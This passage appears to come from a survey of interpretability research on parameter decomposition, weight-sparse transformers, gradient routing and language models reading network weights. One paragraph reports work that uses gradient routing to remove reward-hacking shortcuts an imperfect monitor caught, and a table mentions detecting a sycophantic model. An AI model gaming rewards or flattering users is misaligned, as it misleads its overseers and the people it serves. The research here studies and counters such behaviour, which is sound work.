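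Attribution-based parameter decomposition uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output for a given input. It keeps the k components with the highest estimates, runs the network on their sum alone, and adjusts the components until the output matches the original network's. One test used a network that computes x + ReLU(x) separately for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. The method found a component for each function, and these components used much the same neurons as the original network. It also worked, with more errors, when the 50 neurons were split across two layers. A procedure can therefore be compact in the weights even if it isn't confined to a single neuron or layer.

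The method was impractical for larger networks. Each component took up as much memory as the whole network, and researchers had to guess k in advance. Gradients also often poorly predict the effect of removing part of a network.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. They split each weight matrix W separately into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

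W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one input direction, v, and writes to one output direction, u. Storing a piece takes two vectors instead of a copy of the network. Clustering can later join pieces from different matrices into full components. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which superposition requires.

In place of gradients and a fixed k, small trained networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance, g, for the current input. A value of 1 means that the output depends on the subcomponent, and 0 means that removing it should make no difference. During training, the method multiplies every subcomponent by a mask:

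mask = g + (1 − g) × r, with r drawn at random between 0 and 1

A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays whole, while one with g = 0 can be anywhere from absent to whole. If g = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.7. Training pushes the g's down while keeping the output close to the original, so a subcomponent can have low importance only if randomly removing it barely changes the output.

The stochastic method also corrected an error. In the 50-neuron network, the attribution-based method had split the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs into about 100 components, one per function. The stochastic method found 50 pieces that the network uses together, so the whole matrix is effectively one component. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of the setting k.

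In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the method to transformers. They trained a small one on sequences in which a marker token appears twice, the second time at the end. The network has to output the token that followed the first marker. In the known solution, the first layer adds information about the previous token to each position, and the second layer uses it to attend from the final marker to the token that came after the first marker. The query and key matrices, which determine where the network attends, needed only one subcomponent each, as did the first layer's value matrix. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, probably because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128.

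They also decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Suppressing one or two directions in the first MLP made the right sport much less likely. They suggest that some facts may originate there, well before the middle layers that Meng and colleagues proposed, but two sentences are weak evidence. The weights that detect "Bryant" and the weights that produce "basketball" are needed on the same input, so the data could not be used to separate them.

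### Why removal must work in any combination

A worthless decomposition can pass the obvious test of whether an input needs only a few components, which is to remove all the others at once. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, 3, and the training data contains 1,000 inputs. We could split the weight into 1,000 components of 3, one for each input, and a last one of −2,997, so that they all add up to 3. If we then say that each input needs only its own component and remove the rest, every output is correct. But the decomposition has turned one general rule into a lookup table with an entry for each training example and none for a new input.

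The lookup table fails once some of the unneeded components can stay. With one extra component left in, the network multiplies by 6, and with ten it multiplies by 33. The right decomposition is a single component of 3 that every input needs, so it has no unneeded components to leave in.

Testing every combination also exposes components that cancel. If one adds 5 to an answer's score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either alone changes it, so both count as necessary. A decomposition that passes this stricter test lets researchers combine their explanations. If one set of components accounts for closing brackets and another for choosing pronouns, a network built from both sets should still perform both tasks.

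Random masks test combinations of subcomponents only on average, and with thousands of subcomponents, a random draw will almost never pick the worst combination. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that decompositions trained only on random masks could give worse-than-random predictions under badly chosen masks. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore adds a second optimiser that searches for the most harmful values of r by repeatedly shifting them in whatever direction increases the error. Meanwhile, the main training makes the decomposition robust to these values.

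| Loss term | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most harmful masks found | Makes unneeded subcomponents removable in any combination |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | Keeps average performance good and stops training from stalling early |
| Importance minimality | The importance values g, each raised to a power | Keeps the number of subcomponents needed for each token low |
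| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that many tokens need, more than in proportion | Splits subcomponents that do unrelated jobs |
| Leftover size | The squared difference between W and the sum of its subcomponents | Makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights |

Frequency minimality is the other main addition. Importance minimality doesn't favor splitting a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs, each on four tokens, because one subcomponent used eight times gets the same penalty as two used four times each. The new term gives a subcomponent used s times a penalty of s × log₂(1 + s). Splitting the subcomponent therefore lowers this penalty from 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25, to 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 19.

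### A language model in 38,912 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights on a large collection of text called the Pile. They then split the 24 weight matrices in its attention layers and MLPs, which hold about 28 million of those weights, into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 of these stayed in use, and processing a token required 205 on average, or 2.1 per cent of those in use.

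These 205 subcomponents can be written down with at most about 790,000 numbers, less than 3 per cent of the number of decomposed weights. But a single subcomponent of an MLP matrix can contribute to all 2.4 million weights in that matrix. The computation for one token can therefore involve only a few components and still be spread over nearly all the weights.

The causal-importance function, which finds the subcomponents a token needs, is now an eight-layer transformer that takes in the model's activations from every layer and position. Based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues give, it has roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

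The number of subcomponents in use seems to depend more on the model than on the settings. When the researchers gave the method between half and four times as many subcomponents, 6,500 to 7,000 remained in use each time, by a slightly different count. A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input using a long list of sparse features. Transcoders, by contrast, used almost proportionally more features when given a longer list, often by dividing one feature into several.

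The subcomponents themselves vary more between runs than their number does. The researchers ran the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.52 for read directions and 0.48 for write directions, compared with about 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.61 to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, the subcomponent in which a procedure is found depends partly on the run.

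They also replaced all four MLPs with transcoders and compared how much each method raised the model's loss. For a given number of active parts, decomposition raised it less, but the comparison favoured decomposition because the transcoders had been trained to match each layer's output and not the model's final predictions. When trained on the final predictions, the best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.2, compared with 0.4 for decomposition, under the conditions they had trained in. They did much worse under other conditions. Transcoders trained only on clean inputs raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received inputs containing the errors of earlier transcoders. Decomposition raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in all conditions. This is a good reason to think that decomposition's subcomponents are closer to what the model does, since a transcoder can learn to compensate for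 particular errors that the original model never makes.

### Attention rules that cross heads

Earlier sections treated the attention head as a natural unit. Each layer of this model has six heads, but a subcomponent of the query or key matrix covers all of them, and none of those in the second layer that Bushnaq and colleagues examined lay entirely in one head. They could study the layer's attention as a sum of interactions between pairs of subcomponents. Each pair contributes

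(how strongly the current token activates the query piece) × (how well the two pieces match in that head) × (how strongly the earlier token activates the key piece)

The match also depends on how far apart the tokens are. For one pair in the second layer, it is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, so the pair makes each token attend to the tokens just before it. The query piece is needed on 96.7 per cent of tokens and the key piece on 99.8 per cent. Both have their largest weights in the head that attends most to the previous token, but also have substantial weights in other heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other query pieces made no visible difference.

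Another rule is more concentrated, with most of it in one attention head and a smaller part in a second. A query piece that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" matches key pieces for "it" and "there", which lets the model detect phrases like "there is". The rule is crude because a verb can also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

These results show that one rule can direct several heads, but they are weaker evidence that the heads carry out one joint computation. If two heads independently respond to the same input direction, a single rank-one piece can describe both, and the penalty on the number of pieces favours using one piece instead of two. Comparing the information that the heads move provides a partial check. For attention to recent tokens, the heads mostly read from different parts of the residual stream, which overlap about as much as random matrices would.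 The heads seem to share a rule about which tokens to attend to but copy different information from those tokens.

### A pronoun and a bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues then traced single predictions through the whole model. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and two routes contribute to this prediction. One carries information about gender from "princess" to the next position through attention in the last layer. Removing one subcomponent from this route changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other route detects that "lost" is a verb and makes object pronouns more likely.

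The number of subcomponents behind this prediction depends greatly on the test. A search for the smallest set that worked with everything else removed found six subcomponents. With only these six, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the intact model's, and they also worked when "lady" replaced "princess". But when the second optimiser could restore any mixture of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set chosen to withstand such mixtures had 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability fell to 0.443 under the most harmful masks found.

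The six components can produce the answer, but they can't stop other parts of the model from producing a different one. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that many published circuits probably leave out much of the computation, because researchers found them without adversarial removal. That is plausible, but adversarial removal can put the network into states that no normal input produces, which was also the objection to some successful patches. Some of the 150 components may therefore matter only when unusual combinations of other components are removed.

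Closing a bracket is closer to a procedure. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547, and 158 subcomponents survive adversarial pruning. Attention in the second layer brings information about the opening bracket to the position of "v". Partly in response, a query in the third layer locates an opening bracket and retrieves more detail about its type. MLP subcomponents in the third and fourth layers then raise the probability of ">". Removing the most important one in the third layer lowers that probability to 0.243, removing the most important one in the fourth lowers it to 0.158, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. With both removed, the model shifts towards other closing symbols, such as a round bracket, so it still represents that something is open but has largely lost the information about which type.

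This is good evidence that the general task of closing something and the choice of a particular symbol depend on partly separate weights. But it comes from one short prompt, and a procedure for brackets would also have to handle nesting and longer gaps. The traces also record only how strongly one subcomponent influences another, not the function that links them, so nobody could compute the model's answer from a trace alone.

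### Editing by hand

If a subcomponent has a single job, changing its write direction should change how the model does that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They kept one subcomponent's read direction and replaced its write direction with one that makes the letter "o" a more likely output. The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

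Ordinary training worked better than the manual edit when it had enough data. LoRA adapters trained on 947 examples changed the emoticons with less effect on other text. Adapters trained on only 10 examples did less damage than the manual edit to the text around emoticons but more to text in general. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge picking a task for which the model had unusually specialised subcomponents.

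*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a later Goodfire experiment on the same model, changed even less. To destroy the model's ability to predict German, it trained only one number, the strength of a subcomponent that an automated description had linked to German alone. About four German tokens were enough to reduce the model to guessing on German with little damage to English, whereas LoRA adapters needed 32. The edit also barely affected French and Spanish, although training had protected only English. It did damage Italian, and closer inspection suggested that the subcomponent was not specific to German.

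The comparison favors the edit because the decomposition had already used a lot of German text, a limitation noted in the write-up. A more useful control is a LoRA adapter confined to the same weight matrix, which still badly damaged French, Spanish and Italian. Choosing the right matrix was therefore not enough to protect the other languages, and the direction of the change within it also mattered. But the best edit reversed the subcomponent's sign instead of setting it to zero. A reversed subcomponent can itself disrupt German, so the damage doesn't show that the subcomponent stores the ability.

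### How far the decomposition holds

The subcomponents reproduce the model's behaviour imperfectly. Bushnaq and colleagues express each gap as an amount of training compute, by finding the point in training when the original model had the same loss as the subcomponents.

| What remains of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
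| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

An increase from 2.71 to 2.84 is larger than it looks, because the model had already reached 2.84 after about a quarter of its training. The decomposition is least reliable for whatever the model learned in the remaining three quarters, which may include its subtler procedures.

Harmful masks cause much larger errors. The researchers measured the divergence between the predictions of the masked and original models, which is zero when the predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the second optimiser, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token the same probability would diverge by at most 10.8. So removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents makes the model far worse than uniform guessing.

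Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness but argue that it may be a mistake to require complete robustness. In superposition, circuits that an input doesn't use still add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 idle circuits each add or subtract 0.01. Their contributions mostly cancel, to a total of around 0.3. But an optimiser that removes the 500 negative ones creates an error of 5. It would be odd to conclude from this that the input needs all 1,000 circuits. They suggest a practical standard, that a decomposition should withstand the removals researchers are likely to make when they study or edit a model.

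The argument is reasonable, but it probably doesn't explain all of the failure. The second optimiser had to use the same values of r for all 128 texts in a batch so that it could not exploit the noise on any single text. The practical standard also sets no fixed threshold for calling a subcomponent unneeded, so the number a procedure requires will depend on how hard researchers search for harmful combinations.

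Requiring the components to add up to the weights creates a different difficulty. For example, a matrix might multiply everything by 5, including the three features from the first section, which are arranged 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. We might want one component for each feature, multiplying that feature's direction by 5. But the directions overlap, so the three components add up to a matrix that multiplies by 7.5. If we shrink them until the sum is right, each multiplies its own feature by only 3.3. In a similar test with five features in two dimensions, the stochastic method produced two pieces that are needed for almost every input. These pieces fairly describe a matrix that treats all features alike, but they don't divide the matrix among the procedures that use it.

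More generally, the method separates parts of a network by which inputs they are needed for. A reply under the announcement of the 2026 paper, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, concedes that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if every token used all of them. The modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues uses all five of its frequencies for every sum, so it should be a hard case.

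Even a perfect decomposition would not fully explain the network's computation. The method searches for a short description of the weights that an input uses, which Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. Two rank-one pieces can be equally short to write down, yet their effects can combine simply in one layer and in a complicated way in another, because the neurons between them are nonlinear. The researchers have begun to study these interactions, but they have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

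## Training a network to keep a procedure in few weights

Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for a compact description of a network that ordinary training has already produced. They can also change the training itself, either by limiting how many weights the network can use or by making it learn a chosen ability in a chosen part of the network. These experiments help to show whether a procedure has to spread over many weights or only tends to under ordinary training. Extra training with a group-sparsity penalty concentrated one parity task in a few neurons, but language models are a harder test.

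### Forcing weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network, in which almost every weight is nonzero, and gradually kept fewer. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. At that rate, a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has an average of one nonzero weight per row.

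Each neuron in such a network can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the stream of an ordinary transformer need not change what it computes, but rotating the stream of a sparse one would make most of its zero weights nonzero. A single coordinate is therefore a more meaningful unit in a sparse model than in a dense one.

To look for procedures, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could reach a loss of 0.15 while every other node stayed fixed at its average activation. That loss corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 per cent. A node is a neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge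 is one nonzero weight between two nodes. To find each circuit, they gave every node an on-off switch and trained the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the size of the circuit.

The resulting circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each, removing leftover nodes by hand and working out what the other nodes did.

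### Closing a string with nine weights

Python strings can start with a single or a double quotation mark and must end with the same kind. In code such as print("hello"), the model processes the opening bracket and quotation mark as one token. The circuit that chooses the closing mark has 12 nodes and nine edges, each of which is one weight.

At the opening quotation mark, the first layer's MLP writes two numbers to the residual stream. The first is positive for either kind of quotation mark, which indicates that a string starts here. The second is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one.

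An attention head in the eleventh layer then uses the first number as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the earlier token with a large key, which is the opening quotation mark. The head copies that token's value to the current position. A positive value makes the model close the string with a double mark, and a negative value makes it use a single one.

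Few results come closer to showing a procedure with its own weights. The two neurons and two attention channels that carry out the procedure have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. However, some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

### Counting brackets by averaging

Another task is to close a list with one square bracket if it is flat, or two if it is nested. An attention head in the third layer detects opening brackets. Its queries are almost zero, so it attends equally to every token so far and computes the average of the detector over them. A head in the fifth layer makes the model write two closing brackets if this average is above a threshold.

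Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model writes one bracket too few. If a two-token comment containing an opening bracket comes before the flat list, the average is 2/12, or 0.17, and the model writes one bracket too many.

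Gao and colleagues found that the model made both kinds of mistake. They confirmed the failure on long lists in the full, unpruned model, where the averaged signal weakened as the lists grew. The model has therefore learned a procedure that works on short lists without distractions, and the circuit shows where it stops working. The simple description of the circuit omits another 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons that also contribute.

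The third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type. The researchers could only partly interpret this circuit.

### Are these the model's own circuits?

Gao and colleagues report that the circuits are sufficient and necessary for their tasks. When they removed only a circuit's nodes, performance fell sharply. Removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small had done little damage because other heads compensated, so the sparse models seem to have less backup for these tasks.

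The sufficiency test is weaker than it looks, because the search selects circuits that pass it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and tried the search on a nonsense task. After a phrase like "when rita went to the woods", the circuit had to produce "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. This rule would not help the model predict stories, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95 per cent accuracy. The circuit for the sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes.

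Drori also used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. In all the sentences used for pruning, the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. The full model was right 81 per cent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it didn't rely on that shortcut. But many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that did. Switching off enough nodes can evidently make the remaining ones carry out a procedure that the intact network doesn't use.

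Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits in these experiments too, though less clearly on one of the three tasks. Drori set the removed nodes to zero, and suspects that setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits. But with averages, the pronoun task would have needed around 100 nodes. The objection to the pruning method mostly doesn't apply to the failure on long lists, because that happened in the unpruned model.

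Another way to avoid the problem is to examine single weights without choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one MLP weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "the current token is a digit". To test the rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it didn't. The rule passed if the first undid at least three quarters of the damage from removing the weight and the second undid at most a quarter.

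In OpenAI's sparse model, rules for about 15 per cent of the nonzero weights passed reliably, compared with about 10 per cent in Drori's. In two dense models, the figures were 1.5 and 0.4 per cent. Sparse training therefore seems to give individual weights clearer roles, but most of the nonzero weights still lack a reliable explanation. Some may have roles that these rules can't express, since nearly all the rules concerned just a few neighbouring tokens. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes, so even a complete set of rules would not amount to a procedure.

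### The cost of sparsity

For a given total size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Gao and colleagues improved both by making the model larger, with more neurons but the same number of nonzero weights. They have not been able to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. On harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

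Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of this is an engineering problem, since many neurons go dead during training and chips handle dense matrices much more efficiently than scattered nonzero weights. Even so, Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. A later post about the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to train a special model as a drawback that the researchers accept in return for clean circuits.

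### Bridges to dense models

To learn about ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connected the two with bridges. Each bridge translates between the two models' activations at one point in the network. During training, the researchers also ran hybrids that started in one model and crossed over to the other, and adjusted the sparse model until the hybrids' predictions matched the dense model's.

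For example, a bridge that undoes the rotation of the hidden layer would connect the rotated network from the first section to its sparse version, in which each copying job has its own hidden unit. A researcher could study the jobs in the sparse version and translate the results back to the rotated network.

Gao and colleagues tried this on the quotation-mark task. They gave both models a string that began with a double mark, changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of mark, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In another task, a similar change made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", as though the line had begun with "while", but this effect was weaker.

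The results show that the dense model has directions that control these choices. They are weaker evidence about its weights, because a sparse layer could turn the same inputs into the same outputs by a different calculation. The tests were also preliminary and used a four-layer model. Drori released code for training bridges and trained the sparse models with them, but none of the results used the bridges. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared (2026)* uses less extreme sparsity. It trains models with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in computer-checked proofs, holding between 0 and 90 per cent of the weights at zero.

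### Sending updates to chosen weights

Weight sparsity limits how many connections a network has but not where it learns each ability. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, lets the researcher choose the place. Normally, every training example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies these changes by a mask that depends on the example:

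change in a weight = −learning rate × mask × gradient

Suppose a researcher wants to keep Spanish in one group of neurons. For Spanish text, the mask is 1 for the weights of those neurons and 0 for all other weights, so training on that text changes only the group's weights. After training, the researcher deletes the group. Cloud and colleagues applied their masks to the error signals passing back through activations, while some later versions mask the weight updates directly, as in the formula.

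In one of the first experiments, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to move around a five-by-five grid containing two kinds of goal, a diamond and a ghost. The network had a module for each goal, and when a label showed which one it had reached, the researchers updated only the matching module. After training, the network headed for diamonds when it used only the diamond module. With 5 per cent of goal squares labelled, this worked about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels. But the two behaviours are very simple, and each module could produce sensible movements by itself, whereas part of a language model usually can't produce sensible output alone.

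In a language model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons initially hurt the model's performance on general text more than on text about biology. A larger effect on biology text appeared only after they briefly trained the model on general text to repair it and then retrained it on two biology texts.

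| Increase in loss | Right after deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Biology text | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| General text | 1.94 | 0.03 |

Deletion was therefore far from clean, though some of the loss on biology lasted. The loss was almost as large when the researchers left the 20 routed words out of the measurement, so the neurons had learned more than those words. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once training on labelled examples has produced useful features in the chosen neurons, similar unlabelled examples activate those features too. This reduces the error on the unlabelled examples, which weakens the training signal for learning the same thing elsewhere in the network.

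### Cleaner removal

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, also trained the rest of the network to work without the removable part, by switching that part off for some of the ordinary text. They tested this on stories in English and Spanish, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. Using a language takes grammar as well as vocabulary, so removing Spanish is closer to removing a procedure than removing facts is.

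Even when 20 per cent of the Spanish text had no label, little Spanish leaked into the other weights. The model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after deletion it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7 per cent. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

A second experiment removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia by deleting weights. Retraining then took 350 steps to bring biology back to its normal level, the same as for a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. A model that had unlearned biology after training needed only 50 steps. If the deleted weights had merely switched on knowledge stored elsewhere, biology should have come back much faster, so the result is unusually good evidence that those weights held most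 of what was specific to the subject. The method slowed learning of everything else by about 5 per cent.

The removable part can be large in absolute terms. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added four modules of 49 million weights each to a model with 800 million parameters, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a module had about the same effect as leaving its subject out of training, and users could switch on any combination of modules. The result held in models of up to 5 billion parameters, though Roland and colleagues expect that a wanted and an unwanted ability can't be cleanly separated if they overlap too much. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, calls it preliminary and has not used the method in its production models.

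When all the data had labels, LoRA adapters, which were trained after the main model, removed the subjects about as well as routing did. Routing did better when half the labels were missing. In that case, the model trained with routing predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training, while the model with adapters matched one 85 per cent of the way through. Even 60 per cent is high because much of the skill in predicting a text on virology is knowing ordinary English.

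In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied routing to shortcuts that earned a model rewards without doing the task properly. An automatic monitor caught only some of the shortcuts, and training on those examples updated only a set of added neurons. Deleting these neurons from an 8-billion-parameter model brought its use of shortcuts close to zero, compared with about 22 per cent when the researchers used the same neurons without routing.

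This is less informative about storage than it seems. The shortcuts that the monitor missed hardly appeared during training, perhaps because the ones it detected already earned the reward, so the removable neurons may never have had to absorb the missed ones. Ward and colleagues call their own evidence for absorption weak. Shilov and colleagues had better evidence, because unlabelled Spanish text mainly updated the Spanish weights in their model even with the masks switched off.

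### Do ordinary networks work the same way?

The sparse models show that a language model can close a string or compare bracket depths using a small share of its weights. They provide much less evidence about why ordinary models spread procedures out. Sparse models need far more compute, which suggests that sharing weights is useful, but some of the extra compute is due to dead neurons and unsuitable hardware. In the addition networks, changing only the learning rule greatly altered how many neurons took part in the computation and had little effect on accuracy. Ordinary models probably spread procedures out partly because it is efficient and partly because of how they are trained.

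A sparse model may also use a different procedure from a dense one. Averaging lets a model judge bracket depth with few connections, but a dense model might use a more reliable method, just as the design of the addition networks determined whether they used the Clock or the Pizza. Gao and colleagues note that sparse and dense models mostly have difficulty predicting the same tokens, but this could be true even if the models work quite differently. A more direct test would be to give dense models the same long lists and stray brackets. If they closed the lists correctly, they could not be relying on the sparse model's averaging procedure alone.

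With gradient routing, the researcher chooses where in the network an ability is stored, so finding it there doesn't show where ordinary training would have put it. But knowing the location makes it possible to check other methods for locating abilities, just as researchers can check methods on small networks whose algorithm is known. One team could route an ability into certain neurons, and another could try to find those neurons by ablation, causal tracing or probing.

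## Language models that read raw weights

The most direct way to test whether weights explain behaviour is to print them out and ask a reader what the network does. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave this task to GPT-6 Astra, an off-the-shelf OpenAI language model. They also asked it to repair faulty networks and write new ones, and called these three tasks weight-space programming. Later the same month, in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on newly trained networks and with more attempts at each question.

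| Task | Astra, in Takehi and colleagues | Claude, in Kundu |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 4 of 4 games | 3 of 4 games (14 of 20 attempts) |
| Name the language a model learned from | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Find the attention heads that copy earlier text | Exactly right in 3 of 3 models | Main head found in 15 of 15 runs |
| Pick the sycophantic model of a pair | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |
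| Repair a failing controller in one reply | 0% to 100% success | 0% to 100% success |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at the maths test MATH-500 | 7.9% to 48.1% | 6.7% to 58.1% |

Only the last row uses the same network in both studies, so the table is a poor guide to which model reads weights better.

### Controls against guessing

A language model might name a game correctly just because the game is famous. Kundu therefore wrote the grading rules before each experiment began. An Atari game counted as read only if Claude named it in at least three of five attempts and gave that answer in no more than five of the 15 attempts on the other networks, so a model that always answered "Breakout" would fail. The reading tests also included ten untrained networks, and Claude identified all ten as untrained.

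Another control reordered the hidden units, which doesn't change a network's function and so shouldn't affect a sound reading. Claude named the Atari game in six of eight attempts on the reordered networks, much as before. But Kundu came to regard this control as almost trivial, since Claude reads the weights one input or one output at a time, and reordering the hidden units doesn't change which numbers belong to each. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher control on the game networks from the original study, scrambling the numbers within each weight matrix. Astra and Claude had each named the game in 12 of 12 attempts before the scrambling, and both fell to chance after it.

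### Reading the layout and remembering the rest

Kundu's Atari networks take the 128 bytes of the console's memory as input. Claude picked out the bytes with the largest outgoing weights, and its choices almost exactly matched Kundu's own calculations. For Pong and Breakout, Claude then got the meaning of those bytes from published maps of the games' memory that it remembered from training, not from the weights. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but remembered no map that fitted them, and it failed in all five attempts.

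The networks in the original study were easier to read because each input stood for one square of a ten-by-ten board and one labelled type of object, such as "agent" or "obstacles". Goedecke (2026) turned the first layer's weights into a heatmap with three lines of Python, and argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a person could recognise most of the games from it.

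To test whether Astra could recover more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on new games. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes, and in an earlier network that used only six, it found exactly those six. But it didn't identify that the player hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action. In another game, it described the hazards but not that a spaceship was firing them. This failure may be partly unavoidable, because a network can learn to dodge bullets without representing what fires them.

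Claude did worse when the layout was misleading. Kundu trained networks on four standard control tasks, adding unused inputs and actions so that all four had the same shape. With eight inputs and four actions, the shape happened to match that of a task called LunarLander, and Claude gave that answer in 26 of 28 attempts. When Kundu used ten inputs and five actions instead, the shape matched another published benchmark, and Claude gave that answer in 21 of 28. In the other seven, it identified some inputs as unused and answered correctly. The weights showed which inputs were unused, because training doesn't correct the weights attached to an input that is always zero, but Claude usually didn't use this evidence.

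Claude failed the language test in a similar way. Of three small models, one had learned from Python code, one from Japanese in Roman letters, and one from English, and Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs. It had estimated that the Python model used about 75 to 100 distinct characters, compared with 26 to 38 for the other two, but explained the difference away. Astra's perfect score on this question is less decisive than it looks because, as Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming*, Astra was choosing among three candidates with a stated confidence of only 48 to 62 per cent, whereas Claude was given no list.

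Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, separated reading the weights from recall more directly. In an image classifier trained on the well-known dataset CIFAR-10, Claude found two groups of output weights, which correspond to vehicles and animals. Ahmed then reordered the outputs. Claude found the same two groups in their new positions, but it still named the classes in the dataset's usual order, and all its interpretations of class pairs were wrong.

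### A copying procedure read from matrix products

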